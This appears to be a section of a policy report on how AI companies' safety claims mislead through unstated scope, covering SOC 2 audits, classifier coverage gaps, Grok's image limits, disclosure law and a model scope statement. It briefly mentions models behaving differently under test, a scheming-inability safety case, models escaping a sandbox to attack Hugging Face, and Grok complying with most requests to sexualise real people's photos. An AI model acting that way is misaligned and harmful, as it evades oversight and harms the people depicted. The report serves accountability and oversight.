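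A badge can also lead customers to think that an auditor examined a supplier's model. Suppose a company builds a medical assistant on Claude and gets a SOC 2 report for it. The auditor can check who has access to patients' records and whether the company encrypts them. If the report carves Anthropic out, the auditor has not examined Anthropic's controls. Even with the inclusive method, the auditor would examine Anthropic's security controls, not the model's medical advice. A hospital that saw the badge on the assistant's website could easily believe that an independent expert had approved the whole product.

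The most serious misreading is to treat a security audit as evidence that a model behaves safely. METR's controls, which are fairly typical, include background checks, encrypted laptops, vulnerability scans and training for new staff. None of these concerns how an AI model responds when someone asks it for help with a crime. TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) describes Claude for Enterprise as hosted in a production environment with a SOC 2 Type 2 assessment, which is a claim about where the service runs. Shortening this to "Claude is SOC 2 assessed" makes it sound like a claim about Claude itself.

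All of these mistakes can happen with a genuine report, but a report may also be fake. In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that sells compliance automation software, of producing fake evidence for customers' audits (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The post also alleged that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that then approved the reports with little scrutiny. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, treats these claims as allegations and warns that companies that relied on the reports could face legal exposure if the claims are true.

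An anonymous post is not enough to establish that Delve did this. But if the same party writes both the evidence and the conclusion, a signed opinion is worth no more than the company's own statement, even if it has a precise boundary and a list of exceptions. Customers should therefore look up the audit firm as well as check the scope. They should also be suspicious if many different companies have reports with nearly identical descriptions and tests, since their systems are unlikely to be that similar.

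### What a security audit can support

Anthropic's ASL-3 report from 2025 lists outside attestations among its evidence for the security of model weights. Such attestations are much better evidence of this than of a model's behaviour, because weights are files and a SOC 2 auditor examines who can access files. If the auditor finds that, over a year, the company promptly removed access when people left, reviewed permissions every quarter and fixed known vulnerabilities, thieves probably had fewer easy ways in.

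Anthropic lists its attestations for commercial products, but it also needs to protect model weights on the systems where it trains and studies models. A SOC 2 report that covered only the systems serving customers would provide no direct evidence about a research cluster that held the same weights. To rely on the report as evidence that the weights are protected, a reader would need to know that it covers every place where the company stores them.

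The criteria are also general. An auditor can confirm that a company restricts access to authorised people without assessing whether a well-funded criminal group could get past the restriction. The audit would cover Anthropic's more specific controls, such as two-person authorisation and limits on how fast data can leave, only if Anthropic included them in the system description. An attestation therefore supports the claim that ordinary security is in place, but attack simulations by skilled outsiders are better evidence that the company can resist a particular kind of attacker.

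### What AI safety claims can borrow

The most useful part of the SOC 2 format is the requirement that management describe a system before an auditor gives an opinion on it. An AI company could write a similar description for a classifier, naming the models, products and groups of users in the system and the period covered. It could then list the occasions when the classifier did not run, as an auditor lists exceptions. Such a description in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report would have had to include the human feedback platforms or visibly leave them out.

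A signed management assertion about classifiers would also help, because it would give someone in the company a reason to check the traffic before signing. In METR's report, management confirms its statements "to the best of our knowledge and belief" and accepts responsibility for the completeness of the description. A similar assertion wouldn't guarantee that the signer found every gap, especially if a setting had also turned off the records.

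AI companies should be more cautious about borrowing SOC 2's method of setting the audit boundary. Management chooses the boundary, and a narrow one makes a clean opinion easier to get. This is tolerable for ordinary business software because a customer mainly cares about the product it buys. But the risk from a dangerous model falls on everyone, including people who have no contract with the company, and attackers will look for the products outside the boundary. An auditor who had examined only Anthropic's public products in 2025 could have given a clean opinion on the classifiers and missed the contractors.

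SOC 2 reports are also restricted to readers who understand the system, its risks and its suppliers. METR's report limits its use to customers, business partners and sufficiently informed regulators. Safety claims need to work for a much wider audience. SOC for Cybersecurity, a less well-known examination from the accountants, fits better in both scope and audience. It generally covers the whole organisation and is suitable for general readers, according to the comparison table on the Department of Labor's website. Management is responsible for all the controls in its cybersecurity programme, including those that suppliers operate, so it cannot carve a supplier out. A company can still narrow the examination to one business unit, but only as a departure from the usual scope.

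An auditor can test whether a company reviews access every quarter because everyone roughly agrees on what a review is. There is no similar agreement on how many jailbreaks a biology classifier may let through, or on how to test a model that might behave differently when it detects a test, and no accounting format can supply these criteria. An auditor could usefully verify that a classifier ran on all the traffic a company named, but would need other expertise to judge whether the classifier was good enough.

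### A proposal for auditing frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing to address these problems. In these audits, third parties with secure access to non-public information would rigorously check developers' systems, practices, and safety and security claims. "Frontier" means models no more than about a year behind the best.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Only information security overlaps much with an ordinary SOC 2 examination. The proposal also includes models the company uses only internally, the hardware they run on and how the company makes safety decisions. An individual audit could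 be narrower, but together the audits should cover all of these areas.

Auditors would have more control than under SOC 2, where they test only what management has selected. They could choose their own measures and change the scope when they found a problem. An auditor who could ask for every route to a model would have a reasonable chance of finding a gap like the one at Anthropic.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state how much confidence it justifies, using four AI Assurance Levels:

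- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, which they recommend as a starting point for frontier AI in general. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak about a particular system.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, so that they rely less on the company's statements and can look at risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
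- AAL-3 requires auditors to take still less on trust. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

The levels are useful because an auditor can say they "verified" a classifier whether they read a company's policies or inspected its traffic. But a higher level means both stronger evidence and a wider examination, which readers may want to know separately. A single level would poorly describe a company with very strong evidence about one product and almost none about the rest, so it helps that the proposal requires audit reports to state their scope as well as their level.

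A company usually pays for its own SOC 2 examination, which gives the auditor a reason to please the company. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and impose waiting periods on people who move between companies and auditors. They also want an independent body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Such a body might be slow to set up, but without one, customers would have to judge the auditors themselves.

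## When a true statement about a control misleads

A half-truth is an accurate statement that misleads readers by leaving something out. "No hacker has ever stolen our customers' data" is a half-truth if an employee sold the data last year. A half-truth differs from a false statement, such as Anthropic's claim in February 2026 to have assessed its activities "as a whole", and from silence, which makes no claim. Many statements about partial controls, and some audit badges, are half-truths.

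### The argument, and what can be said against it

Suppose a company writes, "We use classifiers to block help with biological weapons." It runs them on its newest model but not on an older one that is nearly as capable. The argument that this sentence misleads goes like this:

1. Readers will take the sentence to apply to every model the company sells that could help with such a weapon.
2. The classifiers do not run on one of those models.
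3. Readers would want to know this, because an attacker could simply use the older model.
4. The company knew about the limit and could have stated it.
5. Therefore, the company has given readers a false belief about something important, and could have avoided doing so.

The first premise holds even though people don't read general statements as universal, because they allow only for exceptions that don't matter. Someone who hears that a building has smoke alarms doesn't expect one in every cupboard, but does expect them in the bedrooms. The older model matters, so people would expect the control to cover it. The sentence doesn't mislead experts, who know that system cards have limits and look for them in the footnotes. But a customer who reads the launch announcement, or a minister who reads a briefing based on it, may never see the footnote.

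The third premise is false for many limits. If the older model were too weak to help anyone build a weapon, leaving it out of the sentence would do no harm. So the argument must be made separately for each omission, by asking whether a reader who knew about the omitted limit would buy something else, ask another question or take another precaution.

The argument only requires the company to state the limits that satisfy the third premise, and these can often be stated briefly. "We use classifiers on our newest model" is hardly longer than the original. This answers the usual objection to the fourth premise, that no statement can list every limit because coverage varies by model, harm, product, user, attacker, share of traffic and time, and a sentence covering all seven would be unreadable. Disclosure is harder when stating a limit would help attackers find the gap. The company can then weaken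 its claim or say that it has withheld some limits, although either will make the claim less impressive.

The fourth premise also fails if the company didn't know about the limit. Anthropic didn't know that its classifiers were off for its contractors. A company in that position may have been careless, but it didn't deliberately leave the limit out.

### What readers infer from a missing label

The closest evidence on whether readers take partial statements as general comes from experiments on news headlines. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a social network puts warnings on some false headlines but not others. They suspected that readers would take a missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the headline and found it true.

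This inference can be rational. Let π be the reader's initial belief that a headline is true, and c the chance that fact-checkers have checked any given headline. If they make no mistakes and label only the false ones, the probability that an unlabelled headline is true is

π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − c)).

For a reader who starts at 50% and thinks fact-checkers check half of all headlines, this is about 67%. The warnings have removed some of the false headlines from the unlabelled group, so each remaining one is more likely to be true. If fact-checkers also label the headlines they find true, the unlabelled group contains only unchecked headlines and the probability goes back to 50%. (The researchers' own model also allows for mistakes by the fact-checkers.)

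In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans recruited online rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Half the participants saw no warnings. The others saw six of the false headlines marked "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered the perceived accuracy of the marked headlines by about 0.032 and raised that of the unmarked ones by about 0.011 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.018). Both effects are very small, but the second is about a third the size of the first. Of the participants asked about the unmarked headlines, 21.5% thought they had been checked and verified.

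The second experiment asked 1,568 people who shared political content on social media which headlines they would consider sharing. It used a much more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on most of the true headlines.

| Share of headlines participants would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
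|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When the only stamps were "FALSE", people were more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. The researchers had told participants how the labels worked, including that unchecked headlines would have none. Even so, 38.3% of the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps thought the unstamped headlines had been verified, compared with 16.0% of the group that saw both kinds.

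Warnings can therefore do more harm than good if too few false headlines carry them. Based on estimates from the first experiment, warnings raise average belief in false headlines if fewer than about a quarter of those headlines carry one. In the second experiment, which measured sharing, the threshold is about a third.

Other studies are mixed. Clayton, Blair and colleagues tested similar labels in *Real solutions for fake news?* (2019) and found no effect on how accurate people thought the unlabelled headlines were. However, *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with those images, but more receptive to false claims illustrated with images made by humans. This looks like the same inference, although a label about who made a picture is not a check on whether a claim is true. *EEG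 and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study in which telling people that AI had written an Airbnb host's profile lowered their trust only if they thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles.

None of these experiments used statements about AI safeguards. The closest parallel is a document that names only some of a safeguard's limits. If a company states in a system card that a classifier does not cover two products, readers may infer that it covers all the rest, just as participants inferred that an unmarked headline had passed a check. Disclosing only some limits could therefore leave readers more confident that the safeguard has no others than disclosing none would.

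The effect may be smaller in AI, because participants made quick, hypothetical choices about headlines, whereas an official reading a system card has more time and can write to the company. But people can judge a headline by whether the story is plausible. Hardly anyone outside a company can judge whether a classifier is plausibly running on a particular product, so outsiders may rely more on what the company chose to mention. It seems safest to treat the experiments as evidence that the inference is common, not as a measure of how common it is among readers of safety claims.

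### The limits on Grok's images

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 such images of children. The companies announced limits twice in January.

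The first limit, on January 9, reserved image generation on X for paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the standalone Grok app still let people make images without a subscription.

X announced the second set on January 14. According to the German broadcaster DW, X's safety team wrote that it had taken technical steps to stop all users, including subscribers, from using "the Grok account" to edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. X also blocked all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". That block covered the Grok account and the version of Grok built into X.

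| Where people used Grok | Editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing | Generating new images of real people in such clothing |
|---|---|---|
| The public Grok account on X | Blocked for all users | Blocked where illegal |
| Grok within X | Not mentioned | Blocked where illegal |
| The standalone Grok app | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

X's statement was fairly precise for readers who knew that "the Grok account" meant one account on one social network. A version quoted in CCStartup's *X reportedly still allows Grok-created sexualized images despite new ban* (2026) was clearer because it referred to the account "on X globally". But the statement did not list the jurisdictions where the second limit applied, so people could not tell from it whether theirs was included.

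The next morning, Bloomberg's headline was *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), and the article's first sentence likewise said that xAI was disabling people's ability to use the chatbot for this. X had not said that, but many readers got this simpler message because the journalist's summary left out the limit. A company that wants people to understand a limit has to expect such summaries. Adding the sentence "These measures do not apply to the standalone Grok app" would have made the limit hard to leave out.

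The Washington Times (2026) wrote on January 15 that, according to multiple reports, even the restriction on X was not yet working. The Guardian made sexualised videos of real women with the standalone app and was able to post them on X. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a think tank's analysis, which found that an overwhelming majority of the Grok content it examined from mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. The analysis measured explicit content in general, so it doesn't show how much of it depicted real people.

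Reuters ran the most careful test, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. In the first round, around the time of the announcement, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the person was especially vulnerable. In late January it complied with 29 of 43 (67%), a drop that could easily be chance with samples this small. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama were given the same or nearly the same requests and refused them all.

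Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the earlier flood of images. So X's claim about that account was broadly true by then, but anyone who took it to mean that Grok had stopped making such images was wrong.

X and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, including whether they had changed anything between the two rounds. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies". In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted explicit images. Hosting old images is a different failure from making new ones, but people who had relied on the January pledge would probably not have expected either.

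Ofcom, the UK regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12, but Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate whether the standalone Grok service was creating illegal images. The Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other or find through search. It generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic, in which case the service must check users' ages. The investigation therefore had roughly the same boundary as X's limits. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it was still open in mid-October. Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued a provisional finding.

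The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26, which was still pending on December 3. Vergnolle points to an earlier omission in the risk assessments that EU law requires X to do every year. None of X's three reports so far mentioned Grok, although it was built into the network, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok either as part of its service or as a related system. If so, X failed to do a required assessment as well as writing a misleading report.

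### The Federal Trade Commission's test for deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

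These conditions closely resemble the premises above. The FTC looks at the net impression of the whole advertisement or transaction, so a company cannot defend itself just by showing that each sentence is accurate. The policy statement warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. By that reasoning, a footnote in a long safeguards report would do little to defend a company whose launch announcement gave the wrong impression. The FTC also considers the intended audience, so a sentence that would mislead the public might be acceptable in a technical appendix for specialists.

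The FTC distinguishes half-truths from pure silence. In 1984 it decided a case against International Harvester, which had failed for years to warn farmers adequately that its petrol tractors could spray hot fuel at a driver who opened the fuel cap. The FTC held that this failure was not deceptive, because the company's silence did not amount to a claim about the danger. But it found the failure unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An AI company that said nothing about a dangerous gap could therefore still be at fault, though the FTC would have to show a likely injury and not just a false impression.

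The FTC has already acted on a claim about an AI product that was true for only some of its uses. In 2025 it settled with Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC said that Workado had developed the detector to work well only on academic writing, and that it was 53% accurate on general text. The case involved more than a half-truth, because Workado had also claimed to have trained the detector on a wide range of material. But Workado agreed not to make accuracy claims without supporting evidence, and that remedy would suit a half-truth too.

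No comparable case about a frontier model's safeguards has become public. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, asking for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC has not accused either company of deception. A law professor told Reuters that xAI could face an FTC case over Grok for unfair or deceptive practices, but that action by a state was more likely.

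### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California has a rule written specifically for frontier AI. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have more duties. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires three main kinds of disclosure:

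- A large developer must publish its safety framework, follow it, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.
- Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model, giving its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and of other steps they took under the framework. A system card can serve as this report.
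- A large developer must send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are confidential.

None of these duties requires a company to state which models, products or users each safeguard covers. An earlier version of the bill came closer by requiring developers to explain how, if at all, they excluded some models from their safety protocols, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*. The enacted law has no such requirement. The July version would also have made companies publish their assessments of internal use.

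Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about following its framework. The word "misleading" in addition to "false" suggests that half-truths count. The law exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest company can still break the law if it had no reasonable basis for what it said.

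Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how the exception might work. There is no sign that Anthropic left out the contractors in bad faith. It is less clear whether it was reasonable to describe the report as covering all the company's activities, because Anthropic knew about the contractors' platforms and had not considered them. A court would also have to decide whether the omission was material, and a change in the risk rating from "very low" to "low" could support either answer.

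The ban is narrow in other ways. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. A misleading statement about Grok's image limits would fall outside it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, it applies only to large developers, and only the Attorney General can sue. According to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum from $10 million. For a company with billions in revenue, the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably matter more than the fine.

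California has not announced any penalty under the ban or confirmed that it is investigating the best-known complaint, which the Midas Project made about GPT-5.3-Codex. The duty to report incidents may not reveal misleading claims either. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report its models' attack on Hugging Face, because nobody was hurt and the harm was not catastrophic. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since asked for the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation. That would set a minimum for coverage, which disclosure alone does not do.

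A comment on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that a ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. This is a serious problem for disclosing coverage in particular. A large developer must publish a framework, but it can lawfully leave out where each classifier runs. If it includes a detailed scope statement and gets something wrong, it takes on a legal risk that a vaguer company avoids. The good-faith exception reduces that risk, which is a reasonable argument for having it.

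New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. As in California, a published framework will mainly describe the safeguards the company plans to use, so readers will need other evidence to learn where those safeguards are running.

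### What a listed company owes its investors

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it now has to consider securities law when it writes about safeguards. The main anti-fraud provision, Rule 10b-5(b), prohibits untrue statements of material fact. It also prohibits omitting a material fact needed to keep a company's other statements from misleading.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that this second part does not cover pure silence. Macquarie owned terminals that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil. An international rule was about to restrict its use in ships, but the company did not discuss the likely effect in its filings. Its share price fell by about 41% in 2018 when it disclosed that customers were renting less storage. Moab, an investor, argued that regulations had required Macquarie to disclose the risk and that failing to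 do so was fraud in itself. The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that investors can sue under the second part only if the omission made something the company did say misleading. Justice Sotomayor compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake, which is pure silence, with one who tells them he had dessert, which is a half-truth.

Under this rule, a publicly traded AI company that never mentions its biology classifiers does not commit fraud by not disclosing a gap in them. If it tells investors that classifiers protect its models against misuse, and knows that they don't run for a large group of users, it may have told a half-truth. Investors would still have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. They usually couldn't prove this if the company hadn't discovered the gap, as with the one for Anthropic's contractors.

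A stricter rule applies to the registration statement, the document under which a company first sells its shares. Section 11 of the Securities Act allows buyers to sue if the registration statement leaves out a material fact that the law required it to include, even if the omission doesn't make any other statement misleading. Buyers do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. The Court in *Macquarie* cited this section as an example of how Congress creates liability for silence. Anthropic is therefore more exposed to liability for omissions in its registration statement than in its later blog posts.

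A warning can also be a half-truth if it presents a known problem as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California let investors proceed with a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, over filings that referred to the risk of security problems. The investors alleged that the company already knew about a bug that had exposed users' data. By the same reasoning, a company that writes "our safeguards may not cover all uses" could mislead investors if it knows of an important use that the safeguards don't cover.

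Securities law protects investors, however, who may not care about the same gaps as everyone else. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A classifier that is off for 1% of traffic might make no difference to a company's profits and still give an attacker all the access they need. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague optimism, reasoning that no sensible investor relies on it. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer "we take safety seriously" to "our classifier runs on 98% of API traffic", although only the second includes any information about coverage.

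## What a good disclosure should contain

The law punishes some misleading statements about safeguards, but it rarely specifies what a good statement should include. Researchers and regulators have proposed several formats for safety disclosures. All of them cover which safeguards a company has, and some come close to covering where those safeguards run.

### What existing proposals ask about coverage

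*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) lists questions for companies to answer about the models they use internally, in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The list applies to any model that does sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use the model too. Companies would report how far ahead of public models these models are, which tasks they do, how long they run without human direction, which safeguards protect them, how the company tested those safeguards, and roughly how many employees have access.

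Charnock and colleagues list four questions that companies should answer first. One is a good example of how to ask about coverage. It is what proportion of changes to the company's training pipeline a human expert reviews, so the answer has to include both a share and what it is a share of. Another is only about which safeguards "are in place", so a company that checks 0.2% of some internal traffic, as Anthropic did, could truthfully answer "monitoring".

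*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for the reports on internal use that California, New York and the EU expect from developers. A company that left out a kind of evidence would have to explain why, so that readers could distinguish a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. It would also have to present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusions. Both rules would suit scope statements. The template also lets a company with several similar models report on only the riskiest if it explains why the argument extends to the rest. This saves work, but readers would not learn which controls the other models have.

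The EU has the closest thing to an official scope statement. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose rules on such models the European Commission can enforce from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, developers of the most advanced models must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Several of the required items bear on coverage:

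- the versions of the model that the company sells or uses, including differences in their safeguards
- all the safeguards against misuse and other harms, with their limitations
- the kinds of attackers that the company's security is meant to stop
- the foreseeable conditions under which the company's argument for acceptable risk would no longer hold
- new or materially changed safeguards that the company plans for future versions

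The Code treats two products with the same underlying model and different safeguards as versions of one model. A developer with two such products, like Fable and Mythos, would therefore have to describe how their safeguards differ. The Code doesn't specifically require the developer to disclose what share of traffic a safeguard covers or how the developer knows the safeguard is running, though a thorough account of the safeguard's limitations would include both.

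Another approach is to grade what companies have already published. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) scores a public safety claim from 0 to 4 in eight categories and combines the scores into a weighted total out of 100. To score well on scope, a document must name the model, version, product, release conditions and exclusions. Other categories cover the threat model (who might cause harm, and how) and residual risk (the risk that remains after the safeguards).

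Scope counts for only 10 points, so a document that scored zero on it and full marks on everything else would get 90. A vague scope would probably lower other scores too, since nobody can judge the residual risk without knowing where the safeguards run. Still, the scope score is a better guide to coverage than the total. Samadi sensibly rates confidence in the evidence separately, so a careful description of a classifier that nobody has checked can score well but still get a low confidence rating.

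*Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat (2025), proposes a "hazard-aware" system card that tracks changes over time. The card gives each hazard a number and records what the company did about it. In the paper's example, people get dangerous medical advice from a fictional health chatbot by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The company numbers the hazard ASH-2025-0142, strengthens two safeguards and publishes version 1.3 of the card with the date, the hazard and the parts that changed. A reader can see when and why the protection changed. But the entry doesn't record whether the fix reached every product that uses the chatbot, so it is mainly a history of the safeguard's design.

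When a safety case does not state its scope clearly, readers may be unable to tell what it covers. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, and six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the main claim was very broad, although Google DeepMind apparently meant it to cover only harm from misalignment. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and guardrails, how long the argument was supposed to hold, or whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They praised the case as unusually explicit for a public justification for releasing a model, so others are probably harder to interpret.

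*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests writing the limits into the claim itself. Its example of a "constrained claim" is that a system is safe when it handles only text from internal sources and only authorised employees use it. Anyone who repeats such a claim has to repeat the limits too, or deliberately cut them.

### A model statement

None of these proposals covers all the information a reader would need to tell where a control runs. The table below sets out a ten-field statement that draws on them. Most of the fields adapt items from the proposals, such as the EU's on versions, attackers and planned changes, but the fields on the share covered and on verification respond mainly to what went wrong at Anthropic. A company would complete one statement for each control that a safety claim depends on.

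Suppose a company called Fennimore sells two models. Wren 4 is its newest, and Wren 3 is last year's model, which is nearly as capable in biology. Fennimore's website reads, "Wren is protected by advanced classifiers that block dangerous biology." The table replaces this claim with a scoped statement dated December 1, 2026.

| Field | Fennimore's entry | Wrong inference that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
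| Control and harm | A classifier blocks answers that would help someone make a biological weapon. It does not screen for chemical weapons. | The classifier covers every kind of weapon |
| Models and versions | All versions of Wren 4. Not Wren 3, which can give similar help. | Every model called Wren has the classifier |
| Products and platforms | Our app and API. A cloud partner also sells Wren 4 and tells us that it runs the classifier, but we have not confirmed this. | The classifier comes with the model wherever a customer buys it |
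| Users and exemptions | All users except 14 vetted research organisations (about 600 people) and 40 of our staff. We monitor their conversations afterwards. | Nobody can use Wren 4 without the classifier |
| Attackers out of scope | People who steal the model's weights, and employees who can switch the classifier off. | The classifier protects against thieves and insiders |
| Share covered | In October 2026, the classifier ran on 91% of all Wren 4 requests, including those from staff and contractors. Another 6% went through the cloud partner, and 3% skipped the classifier. | The classifier checks everything, or the figure counts only customers |
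| Verification | On November 3, our engineers sent test requests through each of our own routes and compared the classifier's records with our servers' count of requests. No outsider has checked. | An independent auditor has confirmed the coverage |
| Known gaps | About 0.3% of requests skip the classifier by mistake. We will close this route by December 15 and then describe it. | All the uncovered traffic comes from approved exemptions |
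| Start date and planned changes | The classifier has run since March 3, 2026. We will withdraw Wren 3 on March 31, 2027. | Wren 4 has had the classifier since its release in January |
| Corrections | Our head of safeguards will correct any error on this page within 14 days of confirming it. | A statement that nobody has corrected must still be accurate |

Fennimore could replace the original sentence on the website with this: "A classifier blocks help with biological weapons for most users of Wren 4. It does not run on Wren 3, which can give similar help." The new version is less impressive but only a little longer, and it can link to the full statement.

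The share covered depends heavily on which requests Fennimore counts. Suppose Wren 4 received 80 million requests in October and Wren 3 received 20 million. Then the classifier verifiably ran on 91% of Wren 4 requests, but on only about 73% of requests to the two models that could help with a weapon. Fennimore's entry is accurate because it specifies Wren 4, but it would be false to say "Our classifier covers 91% of traffic."

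Fennimore also has to compare the classifier's records with a separate count of requests, because those records don't include requests that never reached the classifier. Anthropic might have found its contractor gap sooner with a separate count.

How useful each field is depends on the reader. The entry on models probably matters most in this example, because an attacker could choose Wren 3, and a business customer could respond by limiting its staff to Wren 4. Few customers would change their plans because of the entry on attackers, but a regulator might. The statement covers only where the classifier runs, so Fennimore would also need to publish test results for the same version to show how well it works.

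### Four contested rules

Four of the rules behind this statement are open to reasonable objections.

**Limits should appear beside the headline claim** because many people never reach the footnotes, such as those who saw only "CBRN" in Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4. But a headline has no room for every limit, and readers who see one or two may assume there are no others, much as people in the fact-checking experiments took a missing warning as a sign of truth. A link to "other limits" helps a little, though many people will ignore it.

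The headline should include the limits that would change the decisions of its likely readers, and the rest can go in the full statement. This test draws on Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), whose *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* uses the term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is true enough for the decision someone has to make. "Wren has classifiers" is not true enough for a customer choosing between Wren 3 and Wren 4. The headline can leave out the 40 exempt employees for that customer, but someone auditing Fennimore's internal security would need to know about them.

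**Treating unverified coverage as unknown.** Fennimore's cloud partner probably runs the classifier, but verification costs money, and a small developer may have no right to inspect a large partner's systems. Fennimore can still report the three groups separately, as it does in the table, so that readers know coverage is at least 91% and could be as high as 97%. This addresses the possible complaint that "unknown" makes a control that probably works look no better than a missing one.

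The rule also changes what a company gains from checking. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish can discourage companies from examining their practices too closely, in case they find something unfavourable. If Fennimore counted the partner's 6% as covered, a check could only lower its headline figure or leave it unchanged, whereas if it counts only verified coverage, a check can only raise the figure or leave it at 91%. The company may still have a reason to avoid rechecking a verified route, since it could find that the classifier has stopped running there. Verification therefore has to expire after a stated period, so that the company can't keep its figure by never checking again.

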